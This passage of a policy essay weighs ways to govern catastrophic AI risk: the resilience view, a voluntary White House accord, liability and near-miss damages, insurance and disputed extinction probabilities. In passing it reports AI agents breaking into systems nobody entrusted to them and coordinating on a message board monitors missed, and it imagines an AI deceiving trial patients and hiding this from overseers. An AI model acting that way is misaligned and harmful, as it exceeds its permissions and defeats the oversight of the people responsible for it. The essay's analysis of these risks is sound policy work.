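Michael Lind, an American political writer, would rely mainly on existing laws, with modifications. *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) compares the current alarm with the response to the pandemic and warns against rushed regulation. Lind notes that President Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, both said in September that existing law already covers dangerous AI products. He also argues that there is no "one" AI to regulate, only tools with different uses in medicine, commerce and defense.

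Covid killed millions of people, so it is an awkward example of a false alarm, even though some pandemic rules did outlast the evidence for them and long school closures set children back. Governments improvised harsh rules partly because they had not prepared milder ones, which supports building resilience more than it supports leaving the law alone. Lind's division by sector also fits finished products better than research models. A medicines agency can judge an AI system that recommends treatments, but it has no obvious authority over an agent that escapes from a laboratory test.

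### Harm from which nobody recovers

Supporters of a ban have a simple objection to all of this. Resilience helps a society recover, and nobody recovers from extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor define resilience broadly, to include keeping a shock, such as the leak of a dangerous model, from causing harm. An AI system that tried to seize control would probably have to break into computers, obtain materials or deceive people, so defenses against criminals would also obstruct it. For example, a supplier that refuses an order for dangerous DNA could prevent an epidemic whether a person or an AI system placed the order.

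"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether its true probability is above zero and that research might settle the matter. It gives the example of the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Astronomers had years to take those measurements, whereas AI researchers can't count on having an answer by any particular date.

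Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to catch bad systems early. If a robot stole paperclips from a shop because it was told to fetch them quickly, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important. A system that hid its aims would be harder to catch, but they treat deception as an engineering problem, since developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect lies. The Hugging Face incident only partly supports this argument. OpenAI stopped its agents, but only after they had broken into systems that nobody had entrusted to them.

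The disagreement is mainly about whether defenders can keep up with AI. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, expects AI to begin recursively improving itself within two to ten years. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* says the resulting models would make irrelevant Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments about what AI cannot do. If so, such models could probably defeat defenses built with weaker AI. But if people using AI can match any AI acting alone, many layers of defense would make a takeover very difficult.

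Being ready to change course deals with this uncertainty for most of their policies, but not for open-weight releases, which no government can reverse. The rest of the program depends less on their theory. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that a gradual start does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies, but it accepts that their policy conclusions may be correct. It argues that if AI is abnormal, it is even more important not to slow down the defenders.

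### Their predictions and the progress of 2026

The economic prediction has held up best. The journalist Derek Thompson is much more worried about AI's dangers than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but they report that he agrees with them about jobs. When they replied to him in May 2026, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and some occupations that looked vulnerable were gaining workers. But a disappointing model is not evidence for their view. They wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who had come to agree with them because GPT-5 was a letdown might have misunderstood their view.

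In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks, but named it as something to watch. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper from December 2026, described AI as rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of American critical infrastructure, faster than operators can safeguard it (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026). This casts some doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow adoption, but strengthens the case for their policy of making society more resilient.

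Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI systems have since roughly matched strong human forecasters but not clearly beaten them, so it would not take much more improvement to refute the first prediction. The second is hard to test, because researchers can't ethically persuade volunteers to do something that seriously harms them. In one study that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, participants could lose at most a £20 bonus.

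They expected AI to take over AI research gradually rather than in one sudden step. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecast that the leading laboratories would automate large fractions of their research and engineering, and that their effective workforces would grow within a year or two from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands. The steep rise in automated research that Anthropic reported in August is hard to call gradual. But no sudden takeover has happened, and reviewers' rejection of the agents' papers suggests that open-ended research is still a real obstacle. If reviewers begin accepting those papers, the prediction of a gradual takeover will be much harder to defend.

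## The case for relying on companies, auditors and courts

Narayanan and Kapoor would still have governments pay for defenses and make companies report incidents. Supporters of the fifth answer would give officials less to do. They think the engineers who build an AI model understand it better than any inspector could, and that their employer already has good reasons to keep it safe, since customers can leave and victims can sue. They also think a new regulator would mostly slow the engineers down.

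People can hold this view without dismissing the danger. Dean Ball, who helped write President Trump's AI Action Plan, thinks it very likely that some form of superintelligence will arrive within 20 years. But he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "meant to be reactive", responding once the public demands something.

### Why a regulator might make things worse

The law professor John McGinnis argues in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022) that officials could not tell which lines of AI research threaten humanity, partly because he considers the danger neither imminent nor probable. They would therefore mistakenly hold back useful research. He adds that national rules might strengthen rogue states against democracies, and that an international ban would fail because nobody can verify what researchers in another country are doing.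 He proposes that governments subsidize AI that poses no existential threat, since building it would teach people about the dangers.

Subsidies have the same problem as rules, because an official who cannot recognize dangerous research cannot reliably recognize safe research either. A wasted grant, however, usually does less harm than a mistaken ban. McGinnis's argument also concerns lines of research, whereas most laws now under discussion concern particular models, which officials can test. His chapter came out four months before ChatGPT, when it was easier to call the danger remote.

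*Rules for Robots*, a 2023 paper from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, warns that a pause or ban would slow well-intentioned companies and could give hostile states, terrorists and hackers the upper hand. This matters most for defensive technology. If a law kept a model that is good at finding software flaws off the market for 45 days, software companies would have to wait to use it to repair their products, while a gang with a stolen or foreign model could attack at once. A law can avoid this by letting defenders use the model first, which is one aim of the federal early-access program. The argument also has little bearing on tests inside a laboratory, because the companies whose models broke into other people's systems in 2026 had good intentions.

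The institute generally prefers resilience to prevention, because markets make society richer and a richer society can cope with more kinds of harm. Across eight scenarios, it finds resilience better in four and prevention clearly better in none. This count doesn't account for how likely each scenario is or how many people would die in it. The institute does consider legal restrictions reasonable if AI software would probably give people easy ways to make dangerous pathogens. Someone would have to test the software to find out, and the developer has a stake in the result.

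### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Trump administration has largely taken this side. Vice President JD Vance praised its preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

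The name is confusing, because the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write it in place of "artificial intelligence". The accord therefore concerns the frontier models that companies already train and sell. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- Internal controls: the company monitors what a model can do and how it behaves, during training and after release. This includes cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should ensure that models do not hack into systems.
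- An internal team: its members check that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
- An outside auditor or evaluator: this firm judges independently whether the controls work.
- Board oversight: an independent committee of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

The accord has no penalties, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that officials announced no way of enforcing it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

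Existing law might put some pressure on companies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, and has used that power against firms that broke published privacy promises. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the commission's chairman helps lead the "Super Intelligence Force", the task force that has been meeting the signatories. Nobody has tested whether a pledge to the president counts as a promise to customers.

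The accord originally had no dates either, but the task force and the companies agreed on some in December. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have their board committees meet by then, in the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor by the deadline, receive the report three years later and still meet its commitment.

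Deutscher (2026) notes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of these practices were in place before the accord and sometimes failed. The Hugging Face break-in was one such failure. The second layer might have helped, since a team dedicated to checking the monitoring could have understood the agents' message board weeks earlier if the company had given it enough staff and authority.

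### Who checks the auditors

The accord does not define who may audit an AI company, what makes an auditor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this a critical gap, because two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigor. An auditor might have helped design the controls it was judging, or might agree to leave the most serious risks out of its review. The gap is real, although Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would probably gain business from the stricter qualifications she recommends.

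Private firms have begun writing standards. The startup AIUC published one, AIUC-1, with advice from prominent AI companies and more than 250 executives at large corporations. The American accountants' association now offers it alongside a security audit, with new tests every quarter. This helps businesses buying AI agents, but a research model that its developer never sells is harder to audit.

Even a qualified auditor has a reason to please the company that chose it. Esther Duflo and other economists tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories picked and paid the firms that measured their pollution. Those auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a common fund and re-measured some of their results. False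 reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less. After the American company Enron collapsed in 2001, even though its auditor had approved its accounts, Congress created a board to inspect and discipline the firms that audit public companies. Both remedies needed a public authority, which weakens the case for replacing regulators with auditors.

Dean Ball accepts this. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he proposes that private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, certify frontier developers. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that took part would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. That would give them a stronger reason to accept an audit than the accord does, but courts would have less power to hold them accountable.

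### How liability deters, and where it stops

Tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they cause, can influence a company before any accident happens. Suppose a developer estimates a 2% chance that its model will do $1 billion of damage, and a $5 million safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would reduce the expected damage by $10 million, so a developer liable for that damage has a financial reason to buy it, even if no official knows the safeguard exists. Without liability, the safeguard would only add to the developer's expenses, because the victims would bear the loss.

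Law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be the main instrument of AI policy. He argues that regulators can make companies follow established safety practices but are bad at getting them to invent new ones, and that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI safe. A company that expects to pay for every accident has a reason to keep looking for safer methods.

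Current American law falls short of this. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his research, Weil writes that victims usually have to prove the company failed to take reasonable care, and that a court would not treat the decision to build the system as such a failure. He would apply strict liability, under which the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. Courts already apply it to some abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting.

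The summer's incidents are now reaching the courts. Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs argue that the company cannot excuse itself by saying the agents acted on their own. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Anthropic warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Companies are evidently paying attention to liability, at least for accidents of this size.

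Liability gives companies too little reason to prevent much larger accidents, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. A safeguard that removed the danger would be worth $10 billion to society but only $100 million to the owners, who can lose no more than the company's value. Extinction is the extreme case, since nobody would remain to sue and no company could pay for even a small fraction of the loss.

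### Charging for near misses

Weil's solution is to make developers pay for risking a catastrophe before one happens. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking a risky drug and hides this from its overseers. The patients are harmed and sue. The developer can afford to compensate them, but the case also shows that its system might have done something far worse. Weil would let the court add punitive damages (money beyond compensation) equal to the expected cost of the disaster the developer risked.

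Suppose the accident does $10 million of harm, and using the system carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, roughly the value that American agencies use, a million deaths would cost $10 trillion. One ten-thousandth of that is $1 billion, so the developer would pay $1 billion on top of the $10 million in compensation. Developers who expected such awards would take account of disasters they could never pay for.

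The award depends almost entirely on a probability that the court would have to estimate:

| Chance of killing a million people | Added charge |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 million |

Honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some such estimate, even if only implicitly. He adds that a jury would know how the system had failed, while a regulator writing rules in advance does not. He is right that a jury would know more, but it might still know far too little to choose between rows of the table.

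The formula also works poorly for extinction risks. At the same probability and value per life, a risk to all eight billion people would bring a charge of about $8 trillion, more than the US government spends in a year. The near-miss charge would bankrupt the company just as the catastrophe would have, and its owners would again care only about the first $100 billion.

Punitive damages also face three legal obstacles. Courts award them only for malice or recklessness, and have never based them on harm that did not happen. The Supreme Court has said that awards more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and here the ratio is 100 to 1. Legislation could remove the first two obstacles and might help with the third. Unpredictable liability can also drive useful products off the market. According to Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial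 Intelligence*, makers of vaccines and airplanes were struggling to get insurance at all by the 1980s.

Weil says his scheme would work poorly if small accidents rarely came before large ones, and warns that developers might learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large ones less likely. Developers could also keep quiet about near misses. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching its own records, and a company that expected to pay a billion dollars for each discovery might not search so hard. Near-miss charges would therefore probably need compulsory reporting and whistleblower protection, and somebody would have to enforce both.

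### How an insurer could price a catastrophe

Insurance makes a developer pay every year for the risk of a future lawsuit. An insurer can inspect a developer, charge less for better safeguards and refuse to cover a reckless one. Weil would make insurance compulsory and require more coverage for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer could release a model only if it found an insurer or set aside enough money of its own. This is close to licensing, except that an underwriter does the official's job.

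Insurers do not always make their customers safer. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout (2025) notes that some have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged box-checking. Insured companies also have less reason to be careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents. Trout concludes that insurance could improve safety at frontier developers, but only if the government intervenes. He suggests a law requiring catastrophe cover, ideally from a mutual insurer owned by the few largest developers. Each would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would want to watch the others closely. Trout works for AIUC, the startup behind the audit standard, which also insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

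Insurance against AI catastrophes is difficult to price because these events violate the usual conditions for insurance. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists several of these conditions, including that losses should be independent and have an upper limit. If thousands of businesses use one model, a single flaw could harm them all in the same week. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) finds that incidents appear to be getting rarer for a given amount of use, while the largest losses appear to be growing.

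Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a price. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) borrows a method from terrorism insurance. The US Treasury asks insurers to estimate their losses from detailed hypothetical attacks. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning, with the wind from the southwest. The paper proposes that an agency regularly write similar scenarios for AI. In one example, a terrorist uses a chemistry model to make a nerve agent and leaves traces of it in 20 New York subway cars. A separate group of underwriters would estimate how often each event might happen and what it would cost, and the agency would publish the results.

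The expected loss per year is the sum of λ × ξ over all the stories, where λ is the expected number of events a year and ξ is the average cost of one. Suppose, using invented figures, that the underwriters give the subway attack a 1 in 1,000 chance each year and a cost of $20 billion, which adds $20 million to the expected loss. A power failure caused by AI, with a 1 in 200 chance each year and a cost of $50 billion, adds $250 million. An insurer covering both would need to charge at least $270 million a year, plus a margin for uncertainty, whereas an analyst who looked only at past disasters would have charged nothing.

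Carpenter and colleagues separate the scenario writers from the underwriters so that a vivid story does not inflate the estimate of its probability. A skeptical underwriter can read an extinction scenario and give it a probability close to zero, but that estimate may not be accurate. Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters' errors about losses average out. When they consider exaggerated fears, they also assume that underwriters' errors about how often a disaster will happen shrink as the imagined disaster grows. For extinction, it seems at least as likely that these errors grow, since there has been no comparable event to check estimates against. The calculations also leave out disasters that nobody has imagined.

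### Why nuclear power needed a cap

Even when insurers can describe a disaster well, they may refuse to cover all of it. In the 1950s American insurers pooled their money and offered $60 million of cover per reactor, while a government study estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in damage. Manufacturers did not want to build reactors on those terms. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators had to buy the private cover, the government promised up to $500 million more, and nobody was liable for damage beyond $560 million. Reactor owners have since replaced the government's share with a joint fund, to which they all contribute after an accident at any plant. The cap has risen to about $16 billion, and victims depend on Congress for compensation above that amount.

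Even without a cap on a company's liability, the state may have to step in. Japanese law put no limit on what the Tokyo Electric Power Company owed after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The company could not pay, so the government provided the money for compensation and took control of the firm.

Weil rejects the Price-Anderson model for AI. He argues that engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst accidents themselves. Capping their liability would remove the deterrent where he most wants it. Without a cap, however, insurers might all refuse to sell the insurance he would require, and the requirement would then work as a ban. A government could prevent that by agreeing to cover the largest losses, as Congress did for reactors. Public money would then depend on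 the developers' safeguards, so the government would have good reason to send in its own inspectors.

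## Whether a regulator can act on a risk it cannot measure

A regulator needs a probability of catastrophe to judge whether a rule is worth its cost, as would a court that charged developers for near misses or an insurer setting a premium. People who work on AI often call the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe "p(doom)", and their estimates range from less than one in 10,000 to near certainty.

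### The estimates in circulation

Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts the probability of catastrophe from AI at 99.99%, according to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said 10 to 25%, and Hinton 10 to 20%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists LeCun's estimate as less than 0.01%. Some of these people mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Hinton told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is "really just making a wild guess".

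Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade stands out for its short time frame. He gave it in September 2026, after a colleague at Anthropic resigned with a similar warning. He also said that current risks are low (Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*), which is consistent with his estimate because his fear concerns future systems.

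Surveys give a better idea of what AI researchers think. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those contacted. About half of the respondents were asked how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

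The wording of the question affected the estimates more than it should have. Grace and colleagues asked a different group how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI. That is only one way for AI to cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet this group's median estimate was higher, at 10%. In a related study they cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked.

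The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to get more careful answers. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records of predicting events such as elections and wars) spent months trying to persuade one another. Few changed their minds. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor call the tournament the best exercise of its kind, though they distrust all these numbers. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a follow-up in the spring of 2023 that brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics. In May and June 2026 the institute asked a new panel about a lesser disaster, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and published the answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

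| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar loss of power, no deadline | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Worried group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Skeptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | More than 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 2% |
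| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | More than 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 10% |

The last two rows suggest that people who seem to disagree about danger may partly disagree about speed. Experts and superforecasters come much closer together on smaller harms. In the 2026 panel, the median expert put the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050 at 62%, and the median superforecaster put it at 70%. California's law on catastrophic risk has a similar threshold for deaths, so legislators who regulate at that level can draw on far more agreement about the risk than those who regulate against extinction.

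Even for catastrophes short of extinction, the panels' estimates are hard to reconcile. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or a $100 billion loss. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be about 85%. The risks overlap, and the experts also counted intangible harms such as a global collapse of democracy, but it is still odd that this panel is so much more pessimistic about five years than another is about 25.

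Language models' estimates vary less than researchers' do. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 models and got a median answer of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. These answers probably reflect published polls, so their agreement gives officials no independent evidence.

### Why Narayanan and Kapoor would set the numbers aside

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters call such a group of past cases a reference class, and Narayanan and Kapoor think there is none for human extinction caused by AI. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but these cases don't show whether developers will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

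A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a civilization-ending asteroid without having seen one, because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them using known physics. Nobody has a tested theory of how AI research and governments will develop, so forecasts of AI risk depend on the forecaster's own judgment. Officials might still trust that judgment if the forecaster had been right often enough before.

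Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no such record could help. They compare two hypothetical forecasters who both know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that he never goes below 1%, so he overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the two give identical answers to 99 questions in 100 and differ by less than a percentage point on the remaining one. Showing with 95% confidence that the first forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

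Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They concede that there may be reasons for underestimates too, but they leave those out because they place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people. In their view, a government should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

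The law professor Matthew Tokson replies in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024) that this principle would invalidate a great many existing laws. He also thinks forecasters have more to go on than Narayanan and Kapoor allow. He divides the catastrophe into steps and finds precedents for each. AI already beats people in many narrow fields, existing systems have pursued goals their makers did not want, and humans have driven many less capable species extinct. A forecaster can estimate the chance of each step and multiply the results.

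The precedents are real, but multiplying the chances of the three steps compounds the uncertainty about each one. Chances of 80%, 50% and 25% give a risk of 10%, while chances of 10%, 5% and 2% give one in 10,000, and the precedents do not rule out either set. Tokson also overstates the survey when he says most experts put the risk at 10% or more. The share was between 38% and 51%, depending on the question.

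Molly Hickman of the forecasting site Metaculus defends the practice on different grounds in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024). She argues that people who state probabilities can be held to account, because others can check who has predicted AI progress well. This check works for predictions about next year's models but less well for predictions about extinction, for the reason the two imaginary forecasters illustrate.

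Nobody can avoid judging existential risk from AI without a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but they have no reference class for that claim either. An official who rejects a safety rule assumes that the danger is too small, or the rule too weak, to justify the cost. Regulators can use benefit-cost analysis to calculate how small the danger, or how weak the rule, would have to be for that to be true.

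### What benefit-cost analysis can settle

American agencies put a money value on preventing a death by looking at what people will pay to avoid small risks. Someone who would pay $120 to escape a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying values the risk at a rate of $12 million per death. At that rate, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of about $4,080 trillion. Now suppose a rule for AI developers costs $50 billion a year. It breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of everyone's death by

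$50 billion ÷ $4,080 trillion ≈ 0.000012,

or about 1.2 in 100,000.

That threshold is very low. Hubinger's estimate comes to roughly 1% a year, so the rule would pay for itself if it removed about one eight-hundredth of that risk. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly over the years, comes to about 5 in 100,000 a year, and the rule would have to remove a quarter of that. Someone who thinks Hubinger's estimate is far too high could therefore still support the rule.

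By the same calculation, an official who believes the rule would halve the risk but rejects it because of its cost must think the yearly risk is below about 2.5 in 100,000. But a vote against the rule doesn't by itself show that an official thinks the risk is that low, since she may think the risk is large and the rule useless.

Agencies already use break-even analysis when they cannot estimate a risk. They calculate how likely a harm would have to be for a rule's benefits to equal its costs. The Department of Homeland Security did this for security rules after the attacks of September 2001, because nobody could estimate how likely another attack was. The difficulty with AI is that a rule might leave the risk unchanged or even raise it, in which case it would have no benefit however many lives are at stake.

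Suppose the yearly chance of extinction is one in 1,000. If the rule works, it cuts that chance by a tenth, which is worth $408 billion a year. If it backfires, it raises the chance by a tenth and does the same amount of expected harm. The rule then passes only if officials are at least 56% confident that it will work.

Making the danger ten times larger lowers the required confidence only from 56% to 51%, because it multiplies both the possible gain and the possible harm from a rule. Someone unsure whether a rule helps or hurts therefore learns little from hearing that the risk is 1% rather than 0.1%.

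Most surveys cover the danger but not how a rule would change it. Saeri and colleagues are a partial exception. When they asked experts to assume "pragmatic mitigations", the number of risks the experts gave more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five. So the experts expect precautions to help, but they were judging mitigations in general, and a legislator can't tell from their answers how much a particular bill would help.

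### Fat tails and tiny probabilities

The economist Martin Weitzman found a different problem with benefit-cost analysis while studying climate change. It arises when very large disasters are not rare enough.

Suppose a disaster costing $1 trillion has a 1 in 10 chance, and each tenfold increase in cost makes a disaster a hundred times less likely. The first disaster adds $100 billion to the expected loss, the next $10 billion, and the next $1 billion, so the total settles at about $111 billion. Now suppose each tenfold increase makes a disaster only ten times less likely. Each larger disaster then adds another $100 billion, and the total grows without limit as more are included. Statisticians call a distribution like the second fat-tailed.

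Weitzman's "dismal theorem" combines fat tails with two ordinary assumptions, that people dislike risk and that losing a dollar hurts more the poorer they are. If the tail is fat enough, the expected loss becomes infinite, and the analysis implies that society should spend nearly everything it has to avoid the disaster. But limited data cannot show how fat the tail is. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) illustrates this with estimates that gave a 5% chance of more than five degrees of warming if carbon dioxide doubled. Warming above six degrees is very unlikely if the tail is thin, but if it is fat, there is more than a 1% chance of warming above ten. Researchers do not have even a comparable starting estimate for AI.

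Alasdair Phillips-Robins, who wrote the paper for the Institute for Law & AI, argues that the loss cannot be infinite because nothing worse than extinction can happen to humanity, so an analyst can cap the loss at the value of human survival. Some philosophers would dispute that extinction is the worst possible outcome. The result then depends largely on the cap chosen. The legal scholar Richard Posner's minimum estimate for the cost of extinction was $600 trillion, which means the $50 billion rule would have to lower the yearly risk by 1 in 12,000 to justify its cost. If the cap instead counts every American at $12 million, the required reduction falls to 1 in 82,000, and if it counts all eight billion people at the same rate, to about 1 in 1.9 million. Including future generations would lower it further, with no obvious place to stop.

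Philosophers use "fanaticism" for a decision rule that lets tiny probabilities of enormous losses override everything else. Posner discusses particle accelerators, which some scientists thought had a tiny chance of creating a "strangelet", a clump of matter that could collapse the planet. Under such a rule, that suggestion alone would have been a reason to ban the machines if extinction is bad enough. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same logic in arguments about AI and compare it with Pascal's wager, in which any chance of eternal damnation is reason enough to believe in God.

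If the loss from extinction is capped at $4,080 trillion, a one-in-a-trillion chance of it is an expected loss of $4,080, which is too little to justify closing a laboratory. Fanaticism becomes a serious problem once an analyst counts trillions of possible future people. Hubinger, and anyone else who puts the chance of extinction at 1% or more, could be wrong for other reasons, but fanaticism is a poor objection to their view because 1% isn't a minute probability.

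Phillips-Robins proposes two safeguards. First, officials should become more skeptical as the claimed benefit grows, since it is easier to believe that a program will save ten lives than that it will save billions. Second, they should never rely on the arithmetic alone. An agency whose case depends on a very small chance of a very large loss should also have to explain in words why the danger is plausible and how the rule would reduce it.

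### The case against deep uncertainty

Some economists think that officials should not attempt such calculations at all. John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, argue that people can discuss pandemics, nuclear annihilation or subjection to robots "only in terms of stories". Phillips-Robins disagrees, calling deep uncertainty incoherent as a concept for practical policymaking. He wants agencies to start from benefit-cost analysis even when the risk is extinction.

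His first argument comes from Milton Friedman, who held that we can treat people as if they assigned a probability to every event, whether or not they admit it. A commuter may say that nobody can know the chance of a subway attack tomorrow, but she still takes the train, which she would not do if she thought an attack likely.

His second is the Dutch book argument, which tries to show that people who ignore the rules of probability will lose money. Suppose an official sells two tickets. One costs $10 and pays $100 if an AI agent escapes from a government test this year. The other costs $80 and pays $100 if none does. A trader buys both for $90 and collects $100 whatever happens. The official loses $10 because her prices imply chances of 10% and 80%, which add up to 90% when they should add up to 100%.

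She could protect herself by not trading. If she would pay at most $5 for the first ticket and sell it for at least $30, nobody can lock her into a loss, and she doesn't have to commit to a single number in between. Phillips-Robins accepts that people can decline a bet but denies that policymakers can, because doing nothing about a danger is also a choice, and if they choose wrongly "reality will make a book against them".

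He is right that officials have to choose, but that doesn't mean they have, or need, one exact probability. An official who puts the risk between 1% and 20% may find that two policies are each defensible somewhere in that range, and pick the one that is easier to reverse. The Dutch book argument also doesn't settle disagreements between people. If one adviser consistently believes 0.1% and another 20%, neither will fall for the trader's trick, but the minister who employs them both still has no number. The argument therefore doesn't remove deep uncertainty in the sense that informed people cannot agree.

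Phillips-Robins argues more convincingly that biases that distort a probability estimate also distort the alternatives, such as a gut feeling that something is too dangerous to allow. Writing the estimate down at least lets other people correct it.

### Precaution against catastrophe

The precautionary principle seems to let officials act on a risk without knowing its probability. Its best-known formal version, maximin (Phillips-Robins calls it "maxmin"), is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

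Phillips-Robins describes a heart drug that will almost certainly save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of causing serious harm that the trials missed. Maximin, which ranks policies by their worst case, would keep it off the market. The principle also works poorly when both regulating and not regulating could be dangerous, as may be true of AI. And if no policy rules out the worst case, they all share it, so maximin can't rank them. Officials could apply the principle only to dangers above some threshold of plausibility, but setting the threshold requires a probability, and then, he says, they might as well do the benefit-cost analysis.

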